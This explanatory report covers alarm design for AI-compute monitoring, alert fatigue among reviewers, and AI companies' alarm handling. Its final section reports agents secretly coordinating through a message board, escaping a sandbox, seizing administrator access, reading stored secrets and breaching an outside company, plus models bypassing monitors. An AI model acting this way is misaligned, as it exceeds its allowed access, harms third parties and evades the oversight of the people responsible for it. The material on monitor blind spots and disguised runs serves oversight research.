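Vovk and Wang (2019) show in *E-values* that a conversion from a p-value to an e-value is fair when the e-value never rises as p rises and the area under its curve between p = 0 and p = 1 is at most 1. For 1/(2√p), the area is exactly 1. In a compliant site's windows, occasional large e-values therefore balance many e-values below 1, and the average is at most 1.

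Finally, the software multiplies the e-values and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows at the smallest possible p-value are enough to trigger it, because 35.4 × 35.4 is about 1,250. If a training run scores above all 5,000 compliant windows from the start, the alarm comes after ten minutes.

The figure of 1,000 comes from Ville's inequality. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) states that the probability that such a product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.001, a compliant site has at most one chance in 1,000 of a false alarm, however long the verifier watches. Ordinary tests don't have this property, so a researcher who keeps collecting data and checking for a significant result will eventually get one by chance. A monitor that runs an ordinary test on every window has the same problem. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey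 of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

Kimpson and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 simulated compliant days. It raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% per day (95% interval 0.05 to 0.44%), consistent with the intended 0.1%. On 200 simulated day-long runs under the hardest disguise, the test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Under another strong disguise, it caught 68% within an hour and all within six hours.

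More time would hardly help catch the 13% of runs that escaped. For 25 of those runs, the product of the e-values did not grow on average, so this test would never reliably catch them. The product grows only if the geometric mean of the windows' p-values is below 0.25, and these runs looked too much like compliant work to meet that condition.

A simpler alternative is to count flags. With independent windows and a 1% false-positive rate, a compliant site has less than one chance in 1,000 of ten or more flags in a day, so ten flags would justify an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues tried such a rule and got two false alarms in 2,000 days. However, it caught fewer of the disguised runs, and the verifier has to decide in advance when to count.

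Suppose that each of the 10,000 clusters in the example now has one meter, and that all 10 violators use the hardest disguise. After a day, the sequential test would have caught 8.7 of them on average and raised about 15 false alarms at the measured rate, so precision would be 37% instead of 3%. If the verifier restarted the test every morning, though, it would get another 15 or so false alarms each day, with few violators left to find.

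If the verifier never restarts the test, it becomes slow to react. On a compliant site, a typical window shrinks the product by about 18%, so after one day it is around 10⁻²⁴. If training then begins, the product has to rise from that value, so even an obvious run would need 18 windows (an hour and a half) at the smallest p-value, instead of two windows. The simulated runs avoided this problem because the training lasted the whole day.

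*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents methods for detecting changes that begin at an unknown time. In one version, the software resets the product to 1 whenever it has fallen below 1. Two extreme windows in a row can then raise an alarm on any day, but the guarantee is weaker because it limits only how often false alarms happen, not the chance that one ever happens. With a threshold of 1,000, a compliant site would go at least 1,000 windows on average before a false alarm, which is only three and a half days. For an average of at least a year, the threshold would have to be about 105,000. Detecting an obvious run would then take four extreme windows instead of two, which is only a slight delay, but a well-disguised run could take much longer to detect.

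### When the windows are not independent

According to Vovk and Wang, multiplying e-values is valid only if they are independent or at least sequential, meaning that each averages no more than 1 on compliant work whatever the earlier windows looked like. Several things could break this condition at a real site.

Comparing every new window with the same reference set can raise the false-positive rate. If the 5,000 compliant windows in that set happen to have unusually low scores, every new window will look slightly too suspicious. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) quantifies this effect for Fisher's test, an older method that also multiplies p-values. With three new windows for every reference window, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate has an actual rate of 20.5%.

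For a reference set of 5,000 windows, the formula gives 5.5% over one day of 288 windows and 26% over 100 days. The e-value test should be less sensitive to chance errors in the reference set. Its product shrinks by about 18% in a typical compliant window, and with a reference set of that size, these errors would usually change this by less than one percentage point. A small reference set would cause a different problem, because it limits how large an e-value can be. With 340 reference windows, the maximum is 9.2, so an alarm would take at least four windows instead of two.

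Lasting changes at the site are a more serious problem. Suppose an operator starts a new compliant workload whose windows all have a p-value of 0.1. A single-window monitor with a 1% threshold would not raise an alarm. But each window has an e-value of 1.58, so the product passes 1,000 after 16 windows, or 80 minutes. The test accumulates a small, steady error in the reference as readily as evidence of training.

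The 2,000 simulated days only partly test this. Kimpson and colleagues kept each site's background jobs fixed all day, so the windows shared some features, and the false-alarm rate was still close to the target. However, the reference windows came from the same simulation as the compliant days, so the mismatch just described could not occur. They warn that false alarms at a real facility could be more correlated, for example because the same background work continues for weeks, and recommend calibrating the test on that facility's own windows.

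Vovk and Wang prove that the average of several e-values is always a valid e-value, whether or not they are independent. But averaging is useless here, because an average can't exceed its largest member, and no single window can score more than 35.4. For one window to reach 1,000, the reference set would need about four million compliant windows, or 38 years of recordings from one site.

Adding up evidence also can't remove false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a compliant scientific program with the same rhythm as training. The longer the program runs, the more certain the alarm becomes. If 1% of the compliant sites in the example ran such a program (an invented share), they would add about 100 false alarms to the 15 that arise by chance, and precision would fall from 37% to 7%.

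In the security centre that Yang and colleagues measured, the most common alerts were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. These made up 49% of alerts, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet*. The software had found exactly what its rules described, so collecting more data would not have prevented these alerts, and somebody had to find out the reason for the activity.

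## How people respond to a stream of mostly false alarms

People investigate alarms less well when most are false. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected malware that thieves had planted to steal customers' card details. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who ignored it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that Target's staff had disabled a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Disabling such functions is common because few security teams trust their alarms enough to let software act on them.

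Alert fatigue is the loss of speed, care or willingness to act in people who receive many alarms, most of them false. The term covers several problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | What happens |
|---|---|
| Overload | The alarms take more hours to check than the reviewers have |
| Learned distrust | Reviewers respond slowly, or not at all, because earlier alarms were false |
| Fading attention | Reviewers become slower or less careful as a shift goes on |
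| Rare targets | Reviewers overlook true alarms because they almost never see one |
| Complacency | Reviewers stop checking for themselves because the monitor is silent |

Hiring more reviewers reduces overload but does nothing about distrust. The evidence on these problems comes from studies of nurses, computer-security analysts and students in laboratories. None of them reviewed alarms about AI compute, so the effects could be larger or smaller for people who do.

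### More alarms than hours

The monitor in the earlier example wrongly flags about 306 of 10,000 clusters each time it checks them. Suppose it checks once a day and a reviewer needs 30 minutes per alarm. The false alarms then take 153 hours of work a day. If each reviewer works six productive hours a day, five days a week, that requires about 26 reviewers on duty each day and 36 on the payroll. The ten or so true alarms add only five hours a day. Thirty minutes is probably too short for any alarm that requires a call to the operator.

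With only 20 reviewers, the team clears 240 alarms a day, and its backlog grows by at least 66 a day. After 30 days, about 2,000 alarms are waiting. If the reviewers take them in order, they reach a new alarm after eight days. After 100 days, roughly the length of a large training run, the delay is almost four weeks.

Even 26 reviewers can check only 312 alarms a day, six more than the usual number of false alarms. If one day brought 60 more false alarms than usual, 54 alarms would be left unread, and clearing them would take nine days, not counting the time needed for true alarms.

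An overloaded team can also leave some alarms unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, calls the share of alarms that never get a decision the "uninvestigated rate". With 20 reviewers, this rate would be about a quarter.

For a violation that lasts weeks, leaving some alarms unread can be better than reading them all late. If the monitor flags an undeclared run every day and reviewers read a random three-quarters of each day's alarms, the chance that they skip the run five days in a row is about one in 1,000. A team that reads every alarm in order would still be reading last week's. The choice has to be random, because reviewers who always skip the least suspicious alarms could skip the same run every day.

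### Obeying an alarm and trusting its silence

Psychologists call what people do when an alarm sounds "compliance" and what they do when it is silent "reliance". Here, "obeying an alarm" and "trusting its silence" are clearer terms, because "compliant" already describes operators who follow the rules.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested compliance and reliance in 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. This fault occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had a spoken alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught every fault but also raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The last two alarms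 were each right in 60% of trials.

Students took 0.82 seconds to report a fault without an alarm and 0.42 seconds with the perfect alarm. With the alarm that missed faults, they took 0.88 seconds, about the same as with no alarm. With the one that raised false alarms, they took 1.91 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge before believing it.

False alarms also made students less willing to rely on the alarm's silence. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a fault, so students using it could have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. They kept checking the gauge anyway, and controlled the joystick worse than students who had no alarm. Misses did not make students slower to respond when the alarm sounded, and those whose alarm often missed faults responded in 0.37 seconds. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people lose trust in the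 whole system.

The students had an easier task than a verifier's reviewers would. More than half of the alarms in the false-alarm group were true, compared with 3% in the example of 10,000 clusters. The students also saw on screen after every trial whether they had been right, while a reviewer might not find out for months, if ever.

People seem to adjust their behaviour to an alarm's precision. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on about that percentage of its alarms. If this pattern held for an alarm that was right 3% of the time, reviewers would follow up only about three alarms in 100. That would be a costly mistake, because under the invented costs used earlier, even a 3% chance of a violation justifies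 an inspection.

The same experiments showed that people who can't check alarms tend to obey all of them or ignore all of them. Reviewers can't check a power meter's alarm using the power trace alone, so they would need other evidence, such as the operator's job records, to avoid both extremes.

People do not always respond differently to more reliable warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored both high-reliability and low-reliability warnings.

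### How reliable an alarm has to be

Wickens and Dixon reviewed experiments of this kind in 2007 and concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. In *Separation Management*, a 2012 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues checked this with a more formal analysis of 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 72%, so it is much less certain than the single figure of 70% suggests.

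Reliability here also means accuracy, which is misleading when violations are rare. The monitor in the example is 96.9% accurate, far above either limit, although only 3% of its alarms are true. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The software passed their test when they included a large set of cases in which it correctly gave no warning, and failed when they included none of them.

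Precision would be a more useful measure for someone who sees only the alarms. Rein and colleagues also looked for a minimum precision, but found no statistically reliable link between precision and how much an aid helped. A regulator therefore can't base a minimum precision requirement on this research.

The opposite danger is complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to stop checking a system when it is highly reliable. The FirstEnergy operators had this problem when they assumed the grid was healthy because they heard no alarms. Reducing false alarms makes reviewers more willing to act on an alarm, but it may also make them slower to notice that a monitor has stopped working.

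### Missing what almost never appears

People searching for something rare often miss it. Wolfe and colleagues first measured this by varying how often a search contained a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

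If a verifier's reviewers overlooked 30% of true alarms, a monitor with a 98.9% detection rate would lead to the discovery of only 69% of violations. Reviewers could well overlook fewer than 30% if they had half an hour and access to job records, because they could look for the reason for an alarm instead of just searching a picture. Reviewers who glance at hundreds of power traces a day would be closer to the people in these experiments.

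Obvious remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was giving people bursts of searches in which targets were common and telling them after each search whether they had been right. That remedy also increased false alarms. Adding known violations to a reviewer's queue, as airports do with fake bombs, would similarly make true alarms less rare.

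Fading attention is a separate problem, though the two can combine. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic studies of attention over a long watch used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. An alarm in a queue stays until somebody reads it, so a moment's inattention does less harm, but the reviewer still has to pay attention while reading it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

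### What nurses do

Some of the best measurements come from hospitals, where monitors record when an alarm starts and cameras can record when a nurse arrives. As recently as 2015, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues noted in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that there was little empirical evidence that alarm fatigue existed in hospitals, although it was widely considered a major threat to patients.

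Bonafide then led a study that filmed 551 hours of care in a children's hospital. Fewer than 1% of alarms required action, and the average response took more than ten minutes, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Nurses responded faster to alarms about potentially lethal heart rhythms, taking 1.2 minutes compared with 10.4 for other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those with more than one.

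Much of the delay therefore looks like the result of overload and sensible prioritising rather than indifference. The nurses' response times also rose by 15% for every hour of the shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse would take about three times as long to respond after eight hours as at the start.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues measured how alarm volume affected response times in three Swedish hospitals (*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, 2025). They collected 396,011 alarms over two months, 85% of them for technical faults such as loose electrodes. Staff confirmed the most serious alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less serious ones in 132 seconds. The median rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour for the most serious alarms, and for every 4.8 additional alarms per hour for less serious ones. At those rates, an extra 250 alarms an hour would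 delay the response by about two seconds for the most serious alarms and 52 seconds for less serious ones.

So staff responded promptly to the alarms labelled serious and let the rest wait. This works only if the labels are right. A monitor of AI compute would probably base its labels on the score, and a well-disguised training run would score low.

Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) had nurses examine 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care and found that 88.8% were false.

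Interviews and questionnaires offer explanations, but they measure what people believe about their own behaviour. One Swedish physician said that staff may not react when the nurse is away because each assumes the alarm is somebody else's problem. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a German survey of 70 nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. Exposure to alarms may matter little, or the sample may have been too small to show its effect.

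### What security analysts do

Security operations centres, where analysts check alerts about possible break-ins, are the closest comparison for a verifier. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The "99%" in the study's title comes from one analyst's remark about false alarms, not a measurement.

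The interviewees explained that in most of these alerts, the rule had correctly matched activity that was allowed. One client sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale triggered an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts could not turn the rule off without losing its protection against real attacks. A verifier would face the same choice with a scientific program whose activity over time resembles AI training.

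In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide particularly relevant measurements from an American supercomputing centre. Over four years, the centre recorded 11 successful attacks, only seven of which had triggered any alert. Reading every alert would not have revealed the other four. Somebody who used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency triggered a single alert among 24,921. The centre also tended to discover attacks during analysts' working hours, which suggests that some went unnoticed overnight.

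Analysts who do read an alert may reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own security operations centre. The analysts judged 83% of the cases correctly, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. A treaty verifier would need a correct explanation as well as a correct verdict, because it would have to justify an accusation to another government.

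An error rate of 17% also limits how much human review can improve precision. If it applied equally to true and false alarms, reviewers of the example monitor would wrongly uphold about 52 false alarms a day and correctly uphold eight true ones, so only about one in seven upheld alarms would be true. Twelve analysts at one centre can't establish a general error rate, but reviewers of this monitor would need a much lower one for most of the alarms they upheld to be true.

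Layman and Roden tested whether more false alarms make people worse at judging alerts. They gave 51 people, mostly recruited from university computing courses, 50 alerts about users who seemed to have logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half the alerts were true for one group, and 14% were true for the other. Both groups caught a similar share of the true alerts, with medians of 83% and 86%. But the precision of their decisions was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second, and the second group took about 40% longer.

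These differences don't prove that false alarms changed anybody's judgement. Someone who upheld 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, because the second had fewer true alerts. The mix of alerts could also explain all of the extra time, if a false alert takes about 24 seconds to dismiss and a true one takes eight to recognise. The experiment also lasted less than an hour, so it could not measure fatigue that builds up over months.

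Industry surveys report more dramatic effects. In a 2022 survey covered by Security Magazine, 62% of respondents said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff leaving. These surveys record opinions and are often done for companies that sell a remedy. By contrast, Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier academic interview study in which security staff did not consider false positives a significant problem.

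### Removing alarms and putting the rest in order

The most direct remedy is to stop useless alarms from reaching anybody. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. Delaying each alarm by 30 seconds would have silenced nearly all of those, though in a hospital that delay can matter. A verifier looking for large training runs can wait much longer.

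Improving how staff handle alarms has helped less. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on alarm management and to 46.9% afterwards. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of nine studies, found that hospitals had reduced the burden of alarms but had rarely checked whether patients did better. Without that check, it is unclear whether hospitals also removed useful alarms.

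Security teams often remove alarms by adding exceptions to a rule, such as one for a particular program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each may have been reasonable when added, but together they can leave large gaps. If a verifier exempted a scientific program because its rhythm resembled training, any training run with the same rhythm would pass too. Giving exceptions an expiry date would at least force somebody to review them.

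Grouping related alarms saves work without discarding evidence. At the supercomputing centre, 2.3% of the targeted machines accounted for 55% of alerts. A reviewer who found one cause behind a machine's alerts could close many at once. Similarly, if a congested link disturbs every chip in a cluster, the verifier should receive one case rather than a separate alarm for each chip.

Software can also rank alerts so that the most suspicious come first. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, using eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test environments. Their software ranks an alert higher if the rule that produced it has a high severity or rarely triggers, or if the same machine has recently produced many alerts or several kinds. It ranks alerts lower if they recur at regular intervals.

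Severity labels alone ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 72% of the time on average, compared with 92% for the combined ranking and 50% for a random order. With 306 false alarms a day, the average true alarm would have 153 false ones ahead of it in a random order, 86 if reviewers sorted by severity, and 24 with the combined ranking. A verifier with half the reviewers it needs could still reach most true alarms.

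The test did not involve human reviewers, and the rules suit computer break-ins better than AI training. An undeclared run might set off a monitor steadily for weeks, and software that treats regular alerts as harmless would rank it lower. Counting alerts per machine has a similar weakness, since the cryptocurrency miner at the supercomputing centre produced only one alert. A verifier would have to develop its own ranking and test it on known violations.

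Of these remedies, rotating staff has the least direct evidence. The nurses' slower responses later in a shift suggest that shorter stints on duty would help, but the researchers observed ordinary shifts and did not compare schedules. Rotation also can't fix overload, because handling the same number of alarms still takes the same number of staff hours.

### When software closes alarms before anyone reads them

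AI triage is meant to reduce overload by having a model investigate each alarm and close those it judges false. Suppose the model closes 90% of false alarms and wrongly closes 5% of true ones (both figures are invented). The reviewers in the example would then receive about 31 false alarms and nine true ones a day. Four reviewers would be enough instead of 26, and precision would rise from 3% to about 23%.

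However, the filter would wrongly dismiss one violation every two days, on average. Reviewers could not tell this from their queue. They would see fewer alarms, a larger share of them true, and would have good reason to trust the filter more. The monitor's detection rate would still be 98.9%, but the combined rate for monitor and filter would have fallen to 94%.

A filter's misses are worse than a tired team's random misses. A reviewer who skips an alarm today may read the next one from the same cluster tomorrow, but a filter that misclassifies a disguised run as permitted work will probably do so every day, and the run can finish without anyone reading an alarm about it.

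*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested how people use such software in radiology. Participants searched mammograms on which a computer had marked suspicious areas. They missed far fewer tumours when the mark was in the right place, but they relied on the marks too much, and incorrect marks led to more false alarms. They missed 21% of tumours when they used the marks only to confirm a decision, compared with 32% when they used the marks interactively. A verifier could similarly ask reviewers to decide before they see the filter's output, but reviewers would then have to read every alarm, so the filter would no longer save staff.

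It takes less work to have people read a random sample of the alarms the filter closed. In this example, the filter closes about 276 alarms a day, and only one in about 560 is a violation. Reviewers who read ten a day would find a wrongly closed violation roughly every eight weeks. The verifier can learn faster by mixing positive controls into the ordinary alarms and counting how many the filter closes.

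## How AI companies handle alarms about their own systems

A company that monitors its own AI models is both operator and verifier. It owns the logs, can read them without permission, and can stop a job at any time. Even so, OpenAI took weeks to stop a series of tests that were going wrong in the summer of 2026. During tests of their hacking ability, its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Its timeline, much of it exact to the minute, lets readers trace each alarm to the decision that followed.

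### Eight weeks of warnings

In May, during training runs, agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving notes for one another on an internal server. OpenAI calls these notes a message board. Agents later used the same server during ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a software flaw.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
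|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff investigated, and the on-call team advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the server's collapse late the night before | Partial fixes; tests resumed on 7 July |
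| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal identities | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |

On 27 June, investigators traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route through the network. Eight days later, the agents' heavy traffic had brought the server down, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

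The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI reports no alarm of its own on those days. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July.

The alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody had reason to link it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of more machines. One agent solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the stop began. OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but on 29 July it was still shutting down a leftover version from the same family of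 models.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests, according to *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report from Diario TI. The company used them mainly on internal coding work. The alarms in the table came from general security tools, which detect odd network traffic but not what an agent is trying to do. Unmonitored sessions don't lower a monitor's measured detection rate, because researchers calculate that rate from the sessions the monitor reads.

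Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. A team saw forbidden behaviour in May, and responders described the message board in June. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". A more sensitive monitor would not have fixed this. OpenAI now plans a protocol that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause or end the activity.

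Anthropic had its own incident in June and faces similar questions. US Representative Casar's office has twice asked the company whether anyone noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs.

The decision on 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the alarm was correct and the right people had looked at it and found the cause, but they let the run continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. ExploitGym may have made the alarm look normal, since an agent in a hacking exercise might be expected to scan a network. Security analysts have the same difficulty with alerts that correctly match permitted activity. This explanation is a guess, and OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

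The published record contains no evidence that alert fatigue was a cause, though it may have played some part. OpenAI's report does not list fatigue or the volume of alarms as a cause, and it gives no figure for how many alarms its responders were handling at the time. The responders on 27 June did investigate, and correctly, which is not typical of people who have stopped taking alarms seriously.

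### Pausing unless the alarm is false

The June tests continued because nobody had shown that they needed to stop. OpenAI has since reversed that default with the 30-minute rule mentioned earlier. It now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alarms page the security, safety and research teams. If those teams cannot "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

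If "conclusively" means 99% sure, responders pause whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the alarm is true. By the break-even formula for acting on an alarm, this makes sense if ignoring a real violation does at least 99 times as much harm as a needless pause. A break-in at another company easily does that much more harm than delaying a test by a few hours. The comparison is closer when the pause would stop the company's largest training run.

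The time lost to the rule depends mainly on the number of false alarms. In an example with invented figures, a company gets 20 top-priority alarms a month, 19 of them false, and responders clear 80% of the false ones in time to prevent a pause. The rest cause an average of 3.8 needless pauses a month, or about 23 hours if each lasts six hours. With ten times as many false alarms, there would be 38 needless pauses a month, totaling 228 hours.

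Even that estimate of needless pauses is probably too low, because responders clear a smaller share of alarms in time when several arrive together. A responder who needs 20 minutes per alarm can clear one within the time limit. If two arrive at once, the second isn't cleared until minute 40, and by then the activity should have stopped. Needless pauses can therefore rise faster than false alarms. The rule also lets a hurried responder avoid a pause simply by calling the alarm false.

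Whether the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June depends on what counts as a false alarm. The agents had scanned the network, so the alarm was true in one sense, but staff who thought the scan was ordinary behaviour for a hacking test could have labelled it a false positive and carried on, even with the rule in force. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a list would probably have helped more in June than the time limit, provided that somebody had rated the alarm as severe enough for the rule to apply.

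According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged in October that false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for every kind of work. Only alarms about frontier training, meaning the training of its most advanced models, can page staff at any hour. Alarms about other traffic page staff only during working hours, and paging is switched off for internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. If tests like ExploitGym count as other traffic, an alarm at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning.

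This matters because, in the July incident, the alarm of 27 June came on a Saturday, those of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Those alarms came from other tools, so the October limits on paging might not have applied to them. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity when nobody dismisses a critical alarm within 30 minutes, so that the response would not depend on somebody being awake. Some critical alarms can already pause a job automatically, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

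Real stops have varied widely in how disruptive they were. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a minor disruption, in which the company paused access to a model that only a limited group of staff was using, after failures that its earlier tests had not caught. The pause in training its most advanced models was much more disruptive, lasting 11 days and ending on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its containment, so a false alarm that responders cleared the same afternoon would cause far less disruption.

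False alarms can also make customers lose work. OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring on some outside use of its models, and a flagged conversation may stop. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that there is no general way to resume such a conversation, so a customer whose conversation was wrongly stopped has to start that piece of work again.

### A replay with hindsight

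In its August report, OpenAI claimed that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October, it gave more detail after replaying the recorded behaviour through the monitors, a test NDTV Profit calls a retrospective simulation. According to NDTV Profit, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox (the isolated test environment) and more than 30 hours before the breach.

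The replay is a realistic positive control because the violation actually happened, and it shows that the monitors can detect this behaviour. But OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran the test, and its engineers had spent weeks studying the incident and improving their searches for such behaviour. A new disguise or method of escape would be a harder test. The published accounts also give no false-alarm rate for the same settings, which matters because a monitor that paged staff about every session would also have passed the replay.

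It is not entirely clear which event "first escape" refers to in the replay. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed confidential data. An alarm half an hour after the agents reached the internet would have given about three days' warning, so the "first escape" seems to be a later step, perhaps one on 9 July.

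A bigger limitation is that the replay ends with the alarm, so it cannot test what OpenAI's responders would have done next. OpenAI believes they would have had time to interrupt the agents, and 30 hours is certainly enough. But in the real incident they had a true alarm, correctly traced to its source, two weeks before the breach. Whether an extra warning would have helped depends on how they would have responded to it.

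An incident in September, which nobody had staged, is better evidence. During a live training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be sealed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. The whole sequence worked, but this is a single success, and nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many similar cases the monitors missed.

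### What the published alarm counts measure

OpenAI first published figures in March 2026, for a monitor that had checked its internal coding agents for five months. According to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), the monitor had analysed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alarms of moderate severity, or about 46 a week, and none of the highest severity. If there were 20 million sessions, that is one alarm per 20,000 sessions. Many of the alarms came from staff deliberately testing the monitor, so the number of real problems was smaller.

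OpenAI offered one piece of evidence that the low count is not due to missed cases. LLMBase reports that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees independently reported through formal channels. But this 100% detection rate comes from an unusual sample, because employees mostly report what is easy to notice. A monitor could catch all of those cases and still miss most of the subtle ones.

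The absence of top-severity alarms has the same weakness. If the monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each such case, it would miss all of three real cases only one time in eight, and all of ten about one time in 1,000. But a monitor that cannot recognise a particular kind of deception will miss it every time. OpenAI acknowledged in March that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. It still published no numerical detection rates in October, according to Diario TI.

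The March figures were also limited to coding agents, so they did not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face a few months later. Those agents were taking a test that the monitor did not cover.

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards, according to an Axios report relayed by Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Most occurred in safety tests, and the sources knew of no tangible harm. At half an hour each, 20,000 such cases would occupy seven reviewers for about a year. The count isn't comparable with the 1,000 alarms in March, because it covers two companies and includes behaviour that testers had set out to provoke.

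According to an account by ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a second stage of software that filters out false positives and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers for review. This is close to OpenAI's 46 a week. The similarity may be a coincidence, or it may reflect how many cases a small team can read, since a company can set its filters to pass only as many cases as its staff can handle. If so, the figures depend more on staffing than on how often agents misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all use of its agents.

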